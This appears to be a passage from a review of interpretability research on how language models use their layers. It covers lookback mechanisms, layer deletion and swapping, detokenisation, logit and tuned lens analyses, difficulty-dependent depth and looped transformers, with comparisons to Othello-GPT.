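*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that the model labels characters, objects and states by their order of appearance. In this account, the model looks back at earlier text twice to answer a question. It first uses the labels of the character and object in the question to find the label of the matching state, then uses that label to fetch the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that order alone is unreliable for items in the middle of a long list. In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, it finds that retrieval also relies on the words linked to an item and on a direct pointer to the item.

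The contrast with Othello-GPT makes sense given what each model has to predict. Othello-GPT always predicts legal moves, which can depend on any part of the board. In the box stories, most of the state never affects the answer, and the relevant part isn't known until the query. These results come from models that answer without writing out intermediate steps, so a model that first lists the contents of each box could behave differently.

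This retrieval can be crude, as the model's handling of removed objects shows. Between about layers 5 and 10, probes can detect that an object has been removed from a particular box, both at the object's token and, more accurately, at the box's label. But when Tang and colleagues erased this information one layer at a time, the model named the object again only when they erased it at the object's token. The model uses a mark that means "removed", regardless of the box.

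This predicts specific mistakes. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark at a single early layer brought the object back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. For CodeLlama, it helped in only 24% of failures when the text removed an object and later put it into another box, because the model then also has to get the order of the two events right.

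## What do the later layers of a language model do?

Several groups have removed, reordered or measured whole layers, instead of probing single properties, to test whether language models in general build features first and predict afterwards.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream passed that point unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy, and swapping did less harm than deleting. However, every model broke down when the first layer was deleted or swapped, and some did when the last two layers were swapped.

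Two different networks could both be this robust. In one, 20 middle layers each add a twentieth of the evidence for the next token. Deleting a layer removes 5% of the evidence, and swapping neighbours changes nothing because the order of a sum doesn't matter. In the other, ten layers build features and the next ten read them. Deleting a layer that builds features leaves nine tenths of them, and only one of the 19 possible swaps of neighbouring layers puts reading before building. Both networks would keep working in almost every test that Lad and colleagues ran. Exchanging the first ten of these layers with the last ten would distinguish the networks, because the second would then have no features to read when its reading layers ran.

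One could run a small version of this test on Othello-GPT by swapping blocks 3 and 4, which both mainly build the representation of the board, then separately swapping blocks 4 and 7, and comparing the damage. If the stages are distinct, the second swap should do far more damage. Some extra damage is likely even if they aren't, because blocks that are far apart receive residual streams of different magnitudes.

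How a model is trained and built also affects its robustness. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares looped models, which run the same layers several times, with models deepened during training by duplicating their middle layers. The deepened models tolerate reordering of nearby middle layers, while fully looped models are more sensitive to it. The deepened models' middle layers may be interchangeable simply because some began as copies of others.

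### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four stages. They looked for signs of these stages in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, and the 2025 revision of their paper adds Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2.

| Stage | What the layers would do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join pieces of words and names into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the output |
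| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | A probe for word meaning improves while the logit lens stays uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the logit lens becomes more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens dominate, and MLP outputs grow |

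Detokenisation now has the best causal support. A tokeniser often splits a word into pieces, which the model must put back together. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that normally have a single token, then compared the stream at the last piece, near the end of Llama 2-7B, with the stream for the intact word. The model reassembles some splits much better than others. It reads "ad" + "vanced" almost as it reads "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft", apparently taking the "d" as the start of a new word.

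Researchers paired good and bad splits that share a piece, such as "po" + "or" (good) and "err" + "or" (bad), and copied activations from the good run into the bad one. If the copied activations carry the relevant information, the residual stream should then resemble the one for "poor". Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap, and no later layer's attention had much effect. When the two splits shared their first piece instead, copying the second layer's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%. So attention fetches the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Othello-GPT's early blocks seem to work similarly, with attention gathering moves and MLPs computing captures. Across twelve language models, detokenisation took place mostly in the first 6–30% of the layers.

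Lad and colleagues found evidence for feature engineering by comparing probe accuracy with logit lens predictions across layers. They trained the probes to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. The probes became more accurate up to the middle layers and then less accurate. Logit lens predictions stayed spread out until about the midpoint, then began to approach the model's final predictions. Lad and colleagues conclude that the features are present in the middle layers before the model uses them to predict.

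But the two curves come from different tokens. The probe results come from the ambiguous word in a purpose-made test, while the lens results are averages over random web text. The meaning of "bank" may not affect which word comes next. Nanda and colleagues' Othello test is stricter because it compares the board and the legal moves at the same position. A language-model version would use sentences in which the next word depends on the ambiguous one. For each sentence, it would record the earliest layer at which the probe gets the meaning right and the earliest at which the lens ranks the correct next word first.

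For prediction ensembling, Lad and colleagues looked at single neurons. If a neuron writes the vector $w$ to the stream, its direct effect on the logits is

$$W_U w$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. For most neurons, this effect is spread over many tokens. A prediction neuron raises a few tokens strongly and leaves the rest almost unchanged, and a suppression neuron lowers a few strongly. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85% of its depth. After that, suppression neurons outnumber them.

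This count depends only on the weights, so averaging over different kinds of tokens can't distort it. But it shares a weakness with the logit lens. An early-layer neuron could promote a token by writing in a form that later layers translate, and the count would not include it as a prediction neuron.

In some models, such as Pythia, logit-lens predictions become less certain in the final layers, even though this last stage is called "sharpening". Suppression neurons can lower the logit of the leading token as well as those of competing tokens. The pattern neurons in block 8 of Othello-GPT likewise lower the logits of legal moves.

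### What the second half contributes

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much layers depend on one another. Their main experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They skipped one layer and recorded how every later layer's contribution changed. If layer $l$ normally adds $\Delta_l$ to the stream and adds $\tilde{\Delta}_l$ after the skip, the relative change is

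$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the output about as strongly. The late layers therefore matter to the output but depend little on each other, as we would expect if each one reads existing features and adds its own contribution to the next-token prediction.

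Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. Some decline is inevitable, because what layer 70 writes at an earlier token can reach later tokens only through attention in layers 71 to 80. But layer 45 has 35 layers above it, so this constraint can't explain a sharp drop at the middle. Logit lens predictions also begin to approach the model's final prediction at about this depth.

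Averaging is less of a concern here because Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect at any token. A small value means no token in their ten problems depended much on the skipped layer.

This result is the closest parallel to the claim about Othello-GPT. Brodjian and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's last two blocks need almost no further information from earlier positions, and much the same seems true of half the network in Llama. But Csordás and colleagues measured how layers affect each other, not what any layer represents. A network that gradually refines a guess without a world model could produce the same results.

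Not all models follow this schedule, either. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly build on what earlier tokens have computed. The model starts to integrate information across tokens at around layer 40, where a single layer collects most of the information.

### Do harder problems need more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, each step needs the result of the one before, so longer problems should push important work into later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

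$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ measures how much skipping layer $l$ affects later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 had an effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 20. The experiment used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts. The score stayed flat as difficulty or the number of steps increased.

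They conclude that the models don't break a problem into parts and combine the results across layers. The score can't fully support this, because it measures only effects on later tokens. If a harder question made the late layers do more computation at the token where the model answers, the score wouldn't measure it.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using one-token answers. In the shortest stories, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model must work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The longest stories chain ten relations. At the final token, the logit lens starts to show words for family relations at about two thirds of the depth in every model. In most small models, easy and hard stories look alike in the logit lens. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct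 answers start to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

So larger models do show a modest dependence on difficulty. The last layers can also make an answer worse. Phi-4-reasoning has the right answer to up to half of the ten-step stories at intermediate layers but to only 10% at the output, where it often predicts a fill-in-the-blank line instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the model was post-trained on a different prompt format.

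They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they updated all the weights, family relations became readable much earlier, and answers to harder stories emerged later than answers to easy ones, but the models lost their general language ability. When they trained only a small update to the attention layers, the models kept that ability and the answers emerged at about the same depth as before. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps.

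The point at which a language model starts predicting the next token may therefore reflect its need to handle every kind of text. Othello-GPT has only one task, so it is a doubtful guide to where prediction should start in a general model. Under the logit lens, its top move is usually legal after the first block, while language models show little progress toward a prediction in the first half of their layers.

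Adding layers doesn't seem to add new stages. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This is only one pair of models, but Karvonen's two chess networks fit the same pattern.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers more support for the gradual account. In the models it examines, the first and last layers turn the stream by almost a right angle, while those in between make small changes. The loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. A simple average would behave this way. If each of $L$ layers contributes an estimate with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their mean has variance

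$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

Doubling the depth then halves this error without any layer doing something new. But a model with this pattern could still work in stages, first averaging many estimates of its features and then many estimates of the next token.

### Early guesses and the limits of the logit lens

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that language models tend to guess very common tokens from the first layer and replace most of these guesses later. This seems to contradict the idea that prediction starts late. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens make up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. By the end, the model has replaced almost 80% of those early guesses.

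They used the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction before the unembedding. For layer $l$, it computes

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the stream. The matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ come from training the lens to match the model's final prediction, so that it can also read what early layers store in another form. With the plain logit lens, the frequent-token guesses disappear, and rare tokens dominate the early layers instead.

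The frequent tokens could come from the lens itself. Suppose the early stream contained nothing useful. The lens would then have to give the same prediction $q$ for every text, and the $q$ that best matches the final predictions $p$ on average is

$$q = \mathbb{E}[p]$$

This is the model's average prediction, which ranks common tokens highest, so a lens with no information about the text would also predict common words.

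Gupta and colleagues checked for such a bias in two ways. First, they found that the average probability the lens gives each token matches the average at the final layer. The uninformed lens would also match, because it predicts exactly that average. Second, they retrained the lens with the influence of the token "the" cut to a thousandth. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers, which is better evidence that the guess comes from the stream. But the lens adjusts the whole vector at once, so a correction that favours other common words could also make "the" more likely.

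Either way, this conflicts little with Lad and colleagues. A guess based on word frequency needs hardly any features. Later layers overturn most guesses, which is consistent with context-dependent predictions starting late.

The layer at which the model's final prediction first ranks top varies with the kind of token. When that prediction is a determiner such as "the", the tuned lens first ranks it top around layer 5 of 32 on average. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, this happens closer to layer 20. The figure for determiners is partly an artifact, because a lens that always guessed "the" would be right at layer 1 whenever the final prediction was "the". Three-token answers to factual questions give a cleaner comparison. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token reaches the top around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. For example, once the model has written "New York",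 it needs far fewer layers to predict "City".

An average over such tokens can look gradual even if each prediction changes abruptly, because different predictions may settle at different layers, such as 5, 12 and 20. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their averages. An average over whole games would also hide the positions in Othello-GPT where the legal moves appear at an earlier layer than the board state, because those positions are mostly late in the game.

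Gupta and colleagues also ran a test without a lens. They copied the activation at the answer position from a question about sentiment into the run for a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a later one. They take this as evidence that the model first collects the valid options and then chooses between them. But, as in the tic-tac-toe experiment, copying at an early layer may fail only because attention has not yet brought the answer to that position.

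The plain logit lens can be misleading even near the output. One example is Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times and is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that the logit lens at the end of an earlier loop matches the model's final top prediction in up to 92% of cases, but only 71% one layer before the end of the last loop. The activations at that later point are very unlikely to contain less information about the next token, but they hold it in a form that the unembedding decodes less well.

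### Content that is not yet a prediction

Wang and Reid use another tool, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change in the stream at one layer normally affects the stream at a later layer $t$:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_l}\right]$$

Applying this matrix and then the unembedding shows which words the current content would promote, on average over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in a band of middle layers, these words describe what the model is working with, and edits along the corresponding directions change its behaviour.

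In one example, the prompt asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The lens recovers "Italy" from a middle layer of Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, although the word is not in the prompt and the answer is the euro. The middle layers therefore hold an intermediate result that the lens can recover, even though the lens at that layer matches the model's final top prediction only 2% of the time across prompts. Because the answer depends on the country, this is more direct evidence than a word-meaning probe provides that the model represents the relevant facts before it predicts the next token. Establishing that order would still require showing that the model can't predict "euro" by another route before it identifies Italy.

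The middle layers also tend to provide the best general features. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Skean and colleagues in which intermediate layers often do better than the last one on other tasks. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all eight models it covers, activations occupy the fewest dimensions in the middle layers and spread out again towards the output. But a compact representation can be incomplete, and these measures don't identify what it contains.

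### The same order in every loop

Looped models, which run the same layers several times, let us study the order of the stages separately from total depth. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four of them in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In most, each loop repeated roughly the sequence that an ordinary model goes through once. Probes for answers to science questions worked best in the middle of a loop, and the logit lens worked better towards the end.

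In Ouro, the early layers of each later loop first undo part of the previous prediction. The logit lens's predictions get worse and then better again, so the model goes back from predicting to representing. Wang and Reid's results are consistent with this. A linear map can convert the representation of "Italy" in the middle of a loop into the one at its end, but not into the one in the next loop, where the model rebuilds the concept. Researchers must therefore repeat an edit in every remaining loop for its effect to last, much as Li and colleagues repeated their edits to the Othello board after every block.

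By contrast, Huginn, a looped model trained to predict only at the end, runs its four-layer core 16 times. It feeds the input back in on every pass and continually recomputes the content from it, so the content stays available throughout. Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn's features improve for about the first ten passes and then level off.
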